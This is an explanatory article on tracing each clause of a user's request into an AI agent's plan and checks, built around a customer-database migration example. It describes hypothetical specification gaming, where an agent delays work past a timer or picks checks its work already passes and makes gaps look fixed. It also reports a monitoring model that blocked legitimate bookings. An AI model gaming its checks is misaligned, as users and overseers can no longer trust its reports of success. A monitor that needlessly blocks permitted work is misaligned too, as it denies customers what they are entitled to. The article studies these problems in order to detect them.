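# Tracing each clause of a user request into an AI agent's plan and checks

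## Background: requirements traceability and agents that plan their own work

In software and systems engineering, requirements traceability means recording which parts of a system implement each requirement and which tests confirm that it is met. Aircraft and medical device regulators require it, but teams in other fields tend to do it inconsistently.

Traceability is now also used with AI agents. People give an agent a long task in a paragraph or two of plain prose, and the agent plans the steps and writes the tests itself. It can miss parts of the request and still produce work that looks complete. Tracing the request means listing its clauses, linking each one to the plan steps that carry it out and the checks that would expose a violation, and having a second model audit the links. A clause is one requirement that the agent could meet or violate independently of the others.

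### Agents, plans and checks

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Developers train it so that its continuation of an instruction is usually a competent attempt to carry the instruction out. To turn the model into an agent, someone wraps it in a second program that executes commands the model writes, such as opening a file or querying a database. The wrapper adds each command's output to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. The loop runs until the model writes that it has finished or the wrapper reaches a limit on time or cost.

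That loop doesn't require a plan, but on longer tasks agents usually write one as a list of plan steps, each describing a unit of work for the agent to do. They also choose checks, which are tests, commands or inspections meant to show whether a clause is met.

Suppose a user writes, "Make the sign-up page load faster, and keep it working in older browsers." The agent might plan to measure the loading time, compress the images, replace the page's script library with a smaller, newer one, and reword the error messages because it already has the file open. To check its work, it loads the page in a current browser before and after the changes and compares the times. The user didn't specify a check, so the agent chose this one. It is a sensible way to check speed, but it doesn't test whether the page still works in older browsers.

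All four steps succeed, the page loads in half the time, and the agent reports success. In an older browser, however, the new library fails to run and the sign-up button does nothing. The agent unintentionally left the second half of the user's sentence out of its plan, and because it wrote the check with the plan in view, it left the same part out of the check. Checks that an agent picks for itself come from the same reading of the request as its plan, so they tend to have the same gaps. Passing them is therefore weak evidence that the agent covered the whole request.

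The same arrangement also allows specification gaming, AI researchers' term for satisfying the letter of a task or its tests while missing what the user wanted. On the sign-up page, the agent could postpone the slow part of the loading until just after the timer stops, which would reduce the measured time but not the visitor's wait. Training gives some reason to expect this. Developers commonly reward agents for completed tasks, and often a program decides what counts as complete, so training reinforces whatever satisfies that program, wanted or not. An agent that also writes its own checks can game them more easily, since it can choose a check that its work already passes.

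To a user reading the final message, an agent that lost a clause by mistake looks much the same as one that gamed its checks, because both report every step done and every check passed. The two problems may need different repairs. Once someone points out the gap, an agent that lost the clause may well fix it, but an agent that games its checks could just as easily make the gap look fixed.

### Traceability as engineers use it

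By 1968, when NATO held a conference on the problems of software engineering, engineers were discussing the gap between a design and the system built from it. A working paper at the conference praised three early projects for making the system under design "contain explicit traces of the design process" (recounted in Cleland-Huang, Gotel and Zisman, 2012, *Software and Systems Traceability*). By the 1980s many national and international standards required traceability, including DOD-STD-2167A, the US military's standard for software development, and vendors were selling traceability tools.

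Traceability still failed in practice, and Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem*, tried to find out why. Over a year they gathered evidence from more than 100 practitioners through focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation of requirements work in progress. They also reviewed over 100 commercial tools and research products. Part of the problem was that practitioners meant different things by "traceability". One meant the ability to stick to a scope that the client had signed off, while another meant the ability to link any text in the statement of requirements to the functions and data it concerned. Gotel and Finkelstein proposed a definition broad enough to cover all these meanings, "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins through specification and development to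 use and later revision. *TraceLLM* (2026), which develops prompts for finding trace links with language models, still opens with almost the same words.

Forward tracing links each clause of a request to the steps and checks in the agent's plan that answer it, which reveals clauses the plan has missed. Backward tracing links each step or check to the clause that justifies it, which reveals work nobody asked for. According to Cleland-Huang and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration expects a traceability analysis to cover both directions, verifying that the design implements every specified requirement and that all the code links back to established specifications and test procedures.

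The usual place to record all this is a traceability matrix, a table with the requirements along one side and whatever answers them along the other. For the sign-up page, a person who had listed the two clauses and then read the agent's plan would draw it like this:

| Clause | Measure loading time | Compress images | Swap script library | Reword error messages | Check: time in a current browser |
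|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the page load faster | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Keep it working in older browsers | | | | | |

Forward tracing reads along the rows and finds the second one empty. Backward tracing reads down the columns and finds that no clause accounts for the new error messages. (They may be an improvement, but the user should at least hear about them.)

Each tick is a trace link, a recorded claim that this step carries out that clause or that this check verifies it. The claim can be wrong. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give the example of a requirement linked to three methods, or small units of code. The three together may not fully satisfy the requirement, a link may lead to the wrong code, or it may have gone out of date. The researchers add that no rule fixes the size of a traceable unit in advance, so one project may trace single requirements in one place and a whole specification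 document in another. They blame this uncertainty for many of the problems people have with traces in practice.

### What trace links do for human developers

People recommended traceability for a long time before anyone tested whether it helps. Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed tested it in a controlled experiment, published as *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability when evolving and maintaining a software system?* (2015). They gave 71 participants real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects that other people had built, with trace links for only half of the tasks. Participants sketched their solutions on paper, so that the results would depend more on understanding the problem than on programming skill. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions, according to *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*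 (Mäder, 2015).

Those are large effects for what amounts to an index, but the experiment measured only how well people find their way around unfamiliar code when they have to change it. It did not measure whether links help anyone notice that a requirement has no code, which is the main thing one would want from a trace of an agent's work. The 24% also covers only time spent on the task, not the time needed to make the links.

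In a follow-up that addressed quality more directly, Patrick Rempel and Mäder studied medium-sized and large open-source projects, 24 in the fullest version of the analysis. For each component, they measured how far the existing links supported a given development activity and compared this with the component's number of defects. Components with more complete traceability had fewer defects, and the relationship was statistically significant. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) presents the two studies together as evidence that traceability "significantly improves implementation speed as well as implementation quality". That wording seems fair for the experiment but goes further than the design of the defect study allows, because nobody assigned traceability to components at random, and a team careful enough to keep its links complete is probably careful about other things too.

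The long-standing objection to traceability is its cost. Finkelstein, in his foreword to the handbook by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, concedes that only a few links ever prove useful, that it is hard to predict which, and that making them by hand is expensive, so teams skimp on them. *R2Code* (2026), a framework that uses language models to connect requirements with code, starts from the observation that links are often missing or inconsistently recorded, so an analyst has to search for the right code afterwards.

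Language models make that search much less work. In TRACER, the single-agent method in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026), one model reads a requirement together with all the code files and sorts the files into relevant and irrelevant in a single pass. A cautious prompt asks only for this sorting, while a second version encourages the model to propose a broader set of links. Engineers call this trace recovery because it reconstructs links after the fact. An agent could instead do trace capture, which is easier, by recording each link as it writes the plan step. Effort is then a much weaker objection to tracing, and the remaining question is how good the links are.

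### Where the agent's case differs

An agent's trace starts from an informal paragraph, while most of the tracing described so far starts from a specification, a document in which somebody has already turned wishes into separate written requirements. Gotel and Finkelstein distinguished between tracing a requirement from the specification into the system, which the tools of the time mostly supported, and tracing it back to the people and statements it came from. They found that most of the problems practitioners attributed to poor traceability lay in the second kind. The tools provided little information about how the specification's contents had come about.

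An agent's user doesn't write a requirements document. The request is both the origin of the requirements and their only specification. Whoever traces it has to write the requirements first, starting by deciding what counts as one clause. The hardest part of the job therefore comes before the requirements are specified, which is the stage where Gotel and Finkelstein found engineers did worst at tracing.

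In their data, practitioners talked to whoever was behind a requirement when the written record was inadequate. They complained most often that they could not find or reach that person. An agent's user is easy to identify but may not be at the keyboard, since people often delegate a long task so they can do something else.

The other difference is that the party whose work is being traced usually writes the trace. Developers in ordinary companies also record their own links all the time, and the results there are not good either. *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability* (Rempel, 2016) describes current traceability practice as mostly ad hoc and often an afterthought, done by people whose mistakes frequently go undetected. It cites an analysis of the traces that manufacturers submitted to the Food and Drug Administration for approval of medical devices. All of the submissions attempted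 to follow the agency's guidelines, but almost all had serious deficiencies, including missing links, redundant links and links at a level of detail that made the reasons for them hard to understand.

Gotel and Finkelstein expected any trace information supplied by hand to be subjective and incomplete, partly because "it is difficult to be reflexive" about one's own work. One of their suggestions was to create a separate role, an independent project documentalist, to record it.

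An agent combines the roles further, because one model reads the paragraph, writes the plan, picks the checks and fills in the matrix. A misreading at the start then carries through all four steps, and that consistency makes the result look sound. The sign-up page's matrix showed the gap as an empty row only because a person had listed the clauses. If the agent had drawn up the matrix after overlooking the older browsers, the matrix would have had no empty row, only a single row that was properly filled in.

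### An example request

A business is replacing the database that holds its customer list. Someone there gives an agent this request:

> Copy our customer records from the old database to the new one. Keep every record, including closed accounts. Don't change the old database. Put phone numbers into international format; where one can't be converted, leave it as it is and list it in a report. I must be able to run the script twice without creating duplicates. Finish with a count from both sides.

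The agent can log in to both databases and write and run programs. The script is the file of commands it will write to do the copying, which the user can rerun later without the agent. A phone number in international format begins with a plus sign and a country code. The user attaches no tests and will look at the result when the agent reports that it has finished.

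## What counts as one clause of a request

A clause is the smallest part of a request that an agent could violate in a finished job while satisfying everything else the user asked for. Each clause needs its own row in the matrix, because no other row would show that the agent had violated it.

Sentences are a poor guide to what counts as one clause. The database request has six sentences but, by this test, eight clauses, three of them in the sentence about phone numbers. Goals don't match clauses either. The goal here is presumably to move the business to the new database without losing track of any customers, and an agent could satisfy every clause without achieving it, for example if the billing software couldn't read the new database. Plan steps rarely match clauses one to one. One step may copy the records and convert the phone numbers, while "Don't change the old database" may need no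 step at all.

Clauses also differ in where a violation would show up:

- A result is something that must exist or be true when the agent finishes, so the user can inspect it then.
- A prohibition applies for the whole job. A single step can break it, even if a later step hides the damage.
- An exception changes what another clause demands in certain cases.
- A quality is a property the result must have, such as speed.
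- A manner of working governs how the agent goes about the job, as in "try it on ten records first". The finished database could look the same either way, so only a record of the agent's actions can settle the matter.
- A report is something the agent must tell the user.

The database request has no clause about how the agent should work, but such clauses are common where agents deal with customers. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 43 separate requirements in the written policy of a simulated airline whose booking clerk is an AI agent. For 29 of them, a checker needs more than the command that changes a booking to tell whether the agent complied. It also needs the conversation or the results of earlier lookups, for instance to see whether the customer agreed first.

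### The eight clauses of the database request

| | Clause | Words in the request | Kind | A way to violate it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Copy the customer records to the new database | "Copy our customer records from the old database to the new one" | Result | The records end up in a test copy of the new database |
| C2 | Include every record, closed accounts too | "Keep every record, including closed accounts" | Result | The script skips closed accounts |
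| C3 | Leave the old database unchanged | "Don't change the old database" | Prohibition | The agent adds a "copied" mark to each old record |
| C4 | Put phone numbers into international format | "Put phone numbers into international format" | Result | The script leaves convertible numbers in their old format |
| C5 | Keep unconvertible numbers as they are | "where one can't be converted, leave it as it is" | Exception | The script blanks the numbers it can't convert |
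| C6 | List those numbers in a report | "where one can't be converted, leave it as it is and list it in a report" | Report | The agent never writes the list |
| C7 | Create no duplicates on a second run | "I must be able to run the script twice without creating duplicates" | Quality | The second run inserts every record again |
| C8 | Give counts from both databases | "Finish with a count from both sides" | Report | The agent counts only the new database |

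Closed accounts don't get their own row because a script that skips them also fails to keep every record, which violates the rest of C2. But the user singled them out, which is a good reason to look at them specifically when checking C2.

C5 and C6 are separate clauses because an agent can satisfy one without the other. It could copy "ask for Jim, ext. 4" faithfully into the new database and never report it, so nobody would know that the entry needs attention. It could also report every such entry but leave the phone field blank. If the two clauses shared a row such as "handle unconvertible numbers", someone could tick it after checking only one of them and miss a failure in the other.

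C5 is an exception to C4 because it changes what counts as violating C4. Read alone, C4 covers every phone number, so an agent trying to satisfy it might guess a country code for a number that has none. C5 exempts those numbers. The matrix should record this relation, since anyone checking C4 without it would report false violations. But anyone who reads C5 too broadly could excuse every number that the script failed to parse.

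### Hard cases

"Every record" counts as one clause no matter how many records there are, although losing a single record violates it. The scope of "every" can be less clear. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification*, a handbook on ambiguity, particularly emphasizes words that look harmless, such as "all", "each" and "every", and the placement of "only". In the database request, "every record" might or might not include test entries that staff made years ago, and "phone numbers", with no "all" in front of it, might or might not mean all of them. Whoever lists the clauses should keep the user's wording and note the doubt beside it.

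"Unless" usually joins two clauses. If a user says "delete closed accounts unless they have an unpaid invoice", an agent can fail by missing accounts it should delete or by deleting accounts it should keep, and either failure can happen without the other.

An agent can violate a clause even if it says "if possible". For example, an agent asked to finish tonight if possible violates the clause by finishing tomorrow when it could have finished tonight. The agent usually decides what was feasible, so if it doesn't finish tonight, it should have to give a reason that someone can check. C5 has a similar weakness, since "can't be converted" may only mean that the agent's first attempt failed.

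A vague adjective in a request still counts as a clause. "Readable" has no sharp boundary, but a report full of raw database codes is clearly not readable. Replacing the word with "under two pages" makes the clause easier to test but may misstate what the user meant. An agent that needs a number can keep the user's word and write its own interpretation beside it, labeled as the agent's.

Suppose the user had also written, "Mark each record in the old database once you've copied it." No agent could satisfy both that and C3. Both belong on the list, with a note that they conflict, because leaving one out would settle the conflict without the user knowing. Other clauses only seem to conflict. C2 and C7 are compatible even if the old database already holds the same customer twice, because C2 requires the agent to copy both entries and C7 forbids only duplicates that a second run creates.

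Splitting can go too far. Without its condition, "Leave it as it is" would mean leaving phone numbers alone, which contradicts C4. Kang and colleagues faced the same problem with the airline's cancellation rule, which lets a customer cancel if they booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason. They kept the rule as one requirement. Splitting it into four rows would make every alternative mandatory, and most legitimate cancellations would fail several of them. A clause should therefore keep any condition or alternative that it depends on. Clauses also shouldn't be split more finely than the user's own wording. C4 doesn't need separate rows for the plus sign and the country code, since those are details for whoever writes the check.

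### Writing clauses in fixed patterns

Engineers have tried to reduce loose wording by giving writers a few sentence patterns to fill in. The best known set is EARS, which came out of Rolls-Royce in 2009. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, describe how they developed it while extracting requirements for engine control systems from an airworthiness regulation. The general pattern is an optional precondition, an optional trigger, and then "the [system name] shall [system response]". It has five versions:

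- no keyword, for something the system must do at all times
- "When", for a response to an event
- "While", for behaviour required as long as the system is in some state
- "If ... then", for handling an unwanted situation
- "Where", for systems that include a particular feature

Unwanted situations got their own pattern because, in the engineers' experience, early requirements often left them out. In EARS, C3 and C5 become:

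> C3: The agent shall not change the old database.
>
> C5: If the script cannot convert a phone number into international format, then the script shall copy the number unchanged.

The pattern makes the writer name who or what has to comply. If C3 used "the script" instead of "the agent", it would allow the agent to alter the old database by hand while inspecting it. In C5, the pattern keeps the condition and the response in one sentence.

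Mavin and colleagues found that most of the regulation's requirements fitted a pattern easily. They counted eight common problems, including ambiguity, vagueness and omission, before and after rewriting the requirements, and five of the eight no longer appeared afterwards. They had adjusted the patterns to that same regulation, so the result probably overstates the benefits of EARS somewhat. EARS has nonetheless remained in use. *Automated Smell Detection and Recommendation in Natural Language Requirements* (2023) reports that many practitioners see it as a good compromise between flexibility and precision, and uses Rimay, a stricter language modelled on it, in which leaving out a required part is a syntax error. Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, put instructions for AI agents into EARS form.

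A tidy rewrite can still change the meaning, as the original EARS examples show. One passage of the regulation required engine makers to substantiate, by tests or analysis, that the control system does its job without unacceptable oscillations in thrust or power. The rewritten version, "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations," drops the demand for evidence and leaves "unacceptable" as vague as before. Another passage covered changes of control mode that result from a fault, while its rewrite covers every change of operational mode, which is stricter. These changes may well have been deliberate, since the engineers treated statements about verification separately from requirements and had certification specialists to consult. But if a user asks an agent to prove something with a test, that demand is a clause of the request, and an agent rewriting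 the request by itself could lose it.

### Tying each clause to the user's words

Quoting the request beside every clause, as in the table above, lets a reader check the rewritten clause against the user's words. A program can at least confirm that the quotation appears in the request.

Xu, Yao and Xu (2026), in *WAR-CRAFT*, built this into a system that revises recommendations of web services, such as a map or email service, for a new application. The user describes the application in a sentence or two. A language model lists the outside services the description calls for, and for each one it must copy out the words that state the need or the step that requires it. An ordinary program then checks whether the copied words appear verbatim in the description.

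The test takes little effort and involves no judgement, so it reliably catches invented quotations. It doesn't check whether the clause follows from the quotation, so an agent could write "remove duplicates from the old database", quote "without creating duplicates", and pass. It also misses clauses that nobody listed. Crossing out every quoted passage in the request and reading what remains can reveal these. In the database request nothing remains, but the list could still be incomplete. The quotation for C6 has to include the words of C5 to capture its condition, so the crossed-out text would look exactly the same if C5 were missing from the list.

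A clause that covers too much can also cause later stages to miss a need. In WAR-CRAFT, a later stage proposes at most one service for each unmet requirement, so if the first model leaves two needs in one item, one of them may not get a service. An agent that writes one plan step per clause would have the same problem.

Xu and colleagues also have some evidence on whether to write the list before looking at the proposed answer. In their main version, the model is given the services already chosen while it writes the list. In a variant, it first writes the list from the description alone, and the final recommendations were slightly worse. Their average agreement with the services real applications had used was 0.625 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.644 for the main version. One reason was that a list written from the description alone sometimes included work that the application could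 do itself. This counts a little against listing clauses first, but the score measures the choice of services, so it is weak evidence about which list left out more of the request. Omissions are the main worry when an agent has already proposed a plan.

### How faithful machine-made lists are

Two of the WAR-CRAFT researchers tested the system's lists of requirements by writing their own from a random sample of descriptions before seeing the system's. The system fully captured 82.8% of the researchers' 261 requirements, partly captured 10.3%, and omitted 6.9%. Length is unlikely to explain the omissions, because the descriptions in the dataset average only 17 words.

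Kang and colleagues ran a similar audit on a much longer text, the airline's 167-line policy. Their system, PolicyGuard, places a second model between the booking agent and the booking system. Before any command that would change a booking, the second model reads the conversation, compares the command with the policy and a checklist, and either lets it through or blocks it with an explanation. GPT 5.4 wrote a checklist for each type of command, and a model then checked the lists against the policy and corrected them. Because a model had also done the review, the researchers didn't treat agreement between the two passes as validation. They extracted the policy's 43 requirements by hand and compared them with the checklists' 48 items in both directions, which amounts to forward and backward tracing.

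They counted a requirement as exact only if the checklist stated it explicitly and in a form that someone could check as written. The checklists captured 34 of the 43 requirements exactly and 8 partly, and missed 1, which prohibits customers from changing cabin class once they have flown any flight in the reservation. Of the 48 checklist items, 5 were stricter than the policy, and 2 of those had no basis in it. One of the 2 required the agent to tell the customer beforehand how long refunds take, though the policy only describes the timing in passing. The checklists also gave some passengers three free bags where the policy allows four.

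These counts depend on how the researchers divided the policy into requirements. They counted "charge for cabin upgrades and refund downgrades" as one requirement, and because the checklist left out the refund, the audit recorded a partial capture. Under the test used here, those are two clauses, because an agent can charge correctly and never refund, and the refund clause would count as missing. The auditors also designed the system, and they examined only one policy.

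Even so, the two audits agree fairly well, and they suggest that a whole list is less likely to be right than a single clause. If each clause had an 82.8% chance of full capture, independently of the others, a list of eight would be fully right about 22% of the time. At a rate of 34 out of 43, the figure is about 15%. These estimates are rough, because errors probably cluster and an ordinary request may be easier than an airline policy, but they are reason enough for the user to read the list.

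Most of the errors in the airline checklists made the second model block actions it should have allowed. In one case with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a customer wrote "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the second model blocked the change because the reply wasn't the literal word "yes". In another, it required a formal offer of insurance, with costs and benefits, after the customer had declined insurance. The agent had completed each task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard, but with it, the agent completed the first task once and the second twice.

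This is why the full policy stayed in the second model's prompt. The prompt identifies the policy as the authority and describes the checklist as "a guide, not a gate", so the model can set aside an item that doesn't apply. Kang and colleagues also tried removing the policy, with GPT 5.4 in both roles. Success on tasks that required a booking change fell from 44% to 29% of attempts, and the share of commands blocked rose from 44% to 60%. However, they changed the rule at the same time so that any unmet item forced a block, and this stricter rule may have caused some of the damage.

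Models also did worse with the policy alone than with both the policy and a checklist. GPT 5.4 completed 58% of tasks in all four attempts with both, compared with 48% with the policy alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better with both, but by margins that chance could explain. An auditor of an agent's plan should therefore have both the clause list and the full request, and follow the request wherever they differ. Kang and colleagues caution that the model won't necessarily follow the original text in such a conflict, but it can't detect the conflict without that text.

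## Linking clauses to plan steps and checks

Once the clauses are on paper, someone can compare them with what the agent says it will do. Suppose that for the database request the agent proposes five steps, S1 to S5, and two checks, K1 and K2:

- S1: Read the active customers from the old database.
- S2: Convert the phone numbers, and skip any row where the conversion fails.
- S3: Insert the rows into the new database.
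- S4: Add an index on the email column.
- S5: Print the new database's row count.
- K1: The script exits without an error.
- K2: The number of rows inserted equals the number of rows prepared.

(An index is a lookup structure that speeds up searches on one column.) An agent that followed this plan exactly would probably violate five of the eight clauses, even though the plan looks competent and every line relates to moving customer records.

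### Two kinds of link

"S2 carries out C4" and "K2 verifies C2" are both trace links, but they record different relationships. In SysML, a diagram language that systems engineers use to model requirements and designs, a part of the design *satisfies* a requirement and a test case *verifies* it. The same terms work for an agent's plan, where a plan step satisfies a clause and a check verifies it.

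A satisfy link is valid if the clause must hold whenever the agent does the linked steps exactly as written. S2 passes this test for C4. S1 and S3 pass it for C1 only together, because S1 reads the records but doesn't copy them, and S3 has nothing to insert without S1. The test therefore has to cover all the steps linked to a clause at once. A verify link is valid if the check would fail whenever the agent violated the clause.

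SysML also has a *refine* relation, which links a requirement to something that describes it in more detail. A note such as "international format means a plus sign, a country code and digits only" refines C4. It records for reviewers how the agent understands the clause, but the plan still needs a step that converts the phone numbers.

All of these differ from a mere mention. S2 and C5 are both about phone numbers that the script can't convert, so a program that matches words would connect them, and a careless model might too. But C5 requires the agent to keep those numbers, and S2 discards the whole customer record. SysML's plain dependency is as loose as a mention. Holt and Perry's *SysML for Systems Engineering* describes it as the weakest relation in the language because it shows only "some kind of (usually) unspecified relationship". A tick in an agent's matrix is no stronger unless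 the agent says which relation it stands for. One remedy is to make the agent write each link as a sentence with a reason. For example, "S5 satisfies C8 because it prints the counts from both databases" is easy to reject, since S5 prints only one count.

Agents also write many checks that test a step but not a clause. K2, for example, reasonably tests whether S3 inserted everything it received. SysML wouldn't allow "K2 verifies S3", because it restricts satisfy and verify to requirements. An anonymous complaint asked the Object Management Group, which maintains the language, to lift that restriction (OMG's *Satisfy, Verify and DeriveReqt could be used with non-requirement elements*). The restriction is helpful for tracing a user's request, because a check on a step can pass even when the step was the wrong thing to do.

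### The facts a link depends on

Even a well-worded step rarely guarantees a clause by itself. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explains why with the example of a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the control computer can only switch the motor and read some sensors. To get from one to the other, an engineer needs facts about the lift. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor switches off. A computer that cuts the motor as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. Jackson writes the general relationship as

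> E, S ⊢ R

where R is the requirement, S is the specification of what the machine does, and E is a set of facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The symbol ⊢ means that R can be deduced from E and S. Jackson insists that the deduction must need no further knowledge of the environment, so any fact it relies on has to be in E. Zave, who developed the framework with him in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), says it lets engineers determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully.

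Leaving out a fact can be dangerous. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* uses the running example of a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the motor speeds up, which normally means that the driver wants to leave. But the motor also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so turning on the air conditioning while parked on a hill would release the brake.

For an agent, the plan steps correspond to S and the clause to R. Suppose the agent corrects S1 to "read every row of the customers table". That step satisfies C2 only if the table holds every customer. If staff moved closed accounts to an archive table, the agent could carry out the step perfectly and still omit all of those accounts. A better link would be "S1 satisfies C2, provided the customers table holds all customers", and the agent could check that condition before copying anything. The agent can't write down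 every such assumption, but it should at least include the ones that could plausibly be false.

### The matrix for the flawed plan

In the matrix below, ✓ marks a link that passes its test, "less" marks a step that delivers only part of what the clause requires, and ✗ marks a step that does the opposite. (✓) marks a link that the agent might well record but fails its test.

| Clause | S1 read active | S2 convert, skip failures | S3 insert | S4 index | S5 print new count | K1 no error | K2 inserted = prepared | Finding |
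|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Copy the records | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | (✓) | No working check |
| C2 Every record | less | less | | | | | (✓) | Weakened |
| C3 Old database unchanged | | | | | | | | Unchecked |
| C4 International format | | ✓ | | | | | | Unchecked |
| C5 Keep unconvertible numbers | | ✗ | | | | | | Contradicted |
| C6 List those numbers | | | | | | | | Dropped |
| C7 No duplicates on a second run | | | | | | | | Dropped |
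| C8 Counts from both databases | | | | | less | | | Weakened |

The "less" entries for C2 have separate causes. S1 leaves out closed accounts, and S2 then discards any active customer whose phone number it can't convert. An ordinary matrix of ticks and blanks could not show these omissions or the contradiction in C5. In such a matrix, the agent could tick S2 for C5 because S2 does handle numbers it can't convert.

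The empty rows for C3, C6 and C7 mean different things. C6 and C7 require actions that no step performs. C3 is a prohibition, and nothing in the plan breaks it as written, but no check confirms that the agent left the old database alone.

Two fractions summarize a matrix:

> Forward coverage = clauses with at least one satisfy link and at least one verify link ÷ all clauses
>
> Backward coverage = steps with a satisfy link to at least one clause ÷ all steps

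If the agent filled in the matrix generously, it would link steps to C1, C2, C4, C5 and C8, and K2 to C1 and C2. Only C1 and C2 would have both a step and a check, so forward coverage would be 2/8, or 25%. A reviewer who applied the tests would reduce this to zero, because K2 passes even if the rows go into a test copy or S1 leaves out half the customers. Backward coverage is 4/5, or 80%, because only S4 is unlinked. S2 counts as linked even though it deletes customers.

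Both figures are therefore counts of recorded claims, and an agent can raise them without improving its plan by adding ticks or listing fewer clauses. For example, omitting C6 and C7 from the list would raise the 25% to 33%.

The forward formula also handles prohibitions badly. A plan can respect C3 without any step that carries it out, in which case forward coverage cannot exceed 7/8. The agent could fix this by adding a step, such as connecting to the old database with a read-only login. That would give C3 a real satisfy link and make an accidental change much harder.

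### Steps that no clause asks for

An unlinked step may still be needed to support a linked step or check. The user didn't ask the agent to log in to the databases or look up their column names, but the agent can't copy anything without doing so. A simple test is to delete the step and see whether a linked step or check fails or works less well. If so, the step is support, and the agent can record what it supports, as in "log in, needed for S1 and S3".

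S4 fails this test because nothing else in the plan searches by email. It would pass if the agent had planned to handle C7 by looking up each customer's email address before inserting the record, since the index would make those lookups faster. A *unique* index, which rejects repeated values, would block duplicates by itself, but it would also violate C2 by rejecting a second customer who shares an address with the first.

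The documentation for GitHub's Spec Kit, a toolkit for planning software with AI agents, is more lenient. Its sample report lists two tasks that match no requirement and marks both as acceptable. One runs a validation guide, which is clearly support. The other, labeled a "polish task", adds explanatory comments throughout the code. No requirement depends on those comments, so they are extra work by the deletion test, although few users would mind them.

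How much an extra matters depends on what it affects and what the user has already said. Comments don't change how a program runs, whereas S4 changes a database that other people may manage. The user who made the database request never mentioned indexes, so the agent could propose S4 and wait for an answer. If the user had already said to leave indexes for later, S4 would contradict that instruction.

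### Tools that trace plans

Spec Kit's analyze command compares three files that describe a feature: a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. Before any coding starts, it lists the requirements, matches tasks to them, and marks each requirement as having full, partial or no coverage. In the sample report, a requirement to lock accounts gets partial coverage because one task locks them but none unlocks them. The report also lists unmatched tasks, contradictions between the files and vague wording. It gives each finding a severity and includes at most 50 findings. The command never edits the files. It can suggest changes, but the user has to approve them, so it can't close a gap by rewriting the requirement without the user's knowledge.

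A gap doesn't always stop the work. According to the documentation, users should fix "critical" findings before they continue. In the sample, a data export requirement with no tasks is only "high", a level at which users may knowingly accept the risk. Get Shit Done (GSD), a planning system for coding agents, is stricter. Its document *Plan Checker Agent* describes a separate agent that reads the plans before execution and fails them if any requirement's identifier is missing.

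A plan can mention a requirement's identifier without meeting the requirement, so the GSD checker also has to find the tasks that cover each requirement and read what they contain, because "a well-named task can be empty". In the documentation's example, a task called "create auth endpoint" sounds like secure login but may leave out password hashing, the scrambling of stored passwords. The checker also compares the plan with the user's decisions, if a file of them exists. It blocks features that the user postponed. It also blocks a plan that builds a table layout after the user chose cards, which is the same fault as S2's treatment of C5.

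By default, each task in GSD should have an automated test or an earlier task that writes one. Because this rule applies to tasks, a clause with no task gets no test. An agent that applied such a rule to the database plan would produce roughly K1 and K2, and neither would reveal a missing customer.

Amazon's coding tool Kiro comes closer to a verify link. Kiro's *Specs* describes a workflow that turns an idea into files of requirements, design and tasks. Kiro writes the requirements in EARS form and can derive property-based tests from them. These tests generate many inputs and check that a general statement holds for each. In an example from Kiro's launch announcement, a parking system must never issue the same ticket number twice, whatever the order of operations. The property's entry lists the requirement it validates (1.2) and the task for writing its test (3.2), so a reader can trace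 any one of the three to the others. The same approach would suit C7, with the property that running the script twice leaves the new database exactly as running it once would.

All three tools trace from requirements that a person or, often, a model has already written. If the agent dropped C6 while turning the user's paragraph into a specification, the later files could still be fully consistent with each other.

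### From links to a conclusion about the request

Suppose an agent had a full matrix and every check passed. The argument that the work is finished would then run:

1. The clause list contains every requirement in the request.
2. Every clause has a discriminating check, meaning one that fails whenever its clause is violated.
3. All the checks ran on the final result and passed.
4. So the result meets the request.

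The argument is valid because any requirement the result violated would be on the list, and its check would have failed. The hard part is establishing the premises. For the database plan, the list is good but no clause has a discriminating check, so a clean run of K1 and K2 establishes almost nothing.

Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* similarly argues that passing property-based tests gives confidence that the code does what the requirements say, because the tests link easily to the written requirements. But Amazon's launch announcement says property-based tests "are not verification or proof", since they try many inputs but not all. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* acknowledges that the requirements document can itself be faulty, and introduces an optional step to examine it before any design or code exists.

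This argument doesn't involve plan steps. With a complete list and discriminating checks, a user could ignore the plan and just inspect the result. Satisfy links still help, partly by giving early warning. The matrix above exposed C2, C5, C6, C7 and C8 before the agent had copied any rows, when S1 could be corrected by changing "active" to "all". If the user had first learned about C7 from a second run, the duplicates would already have been in the new database, perhaps with staff working on them.

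Satisfy links also help with clauses that no available check can decide. If the user had added "Don't send customer details to any outside service", nothing in either database would show whether the agent had obeyed. A plan in which no step contacts an outside service is some evidence that the agent will obey, though fairly weak evidence, because an agent can do things that its plan doesn't mention.

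C7 is a milder case. A check can run the script twice today, but the user may run it again in six months, after customers have changed their names and addresses. If the step says "find each record by customer number and update it if it is already there", and customer numbers never change, there is reason to expect no duplicates then either. This is Jackson's deduction again, and it covers runs that nobody tested.

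### An experiment with a traceability graph

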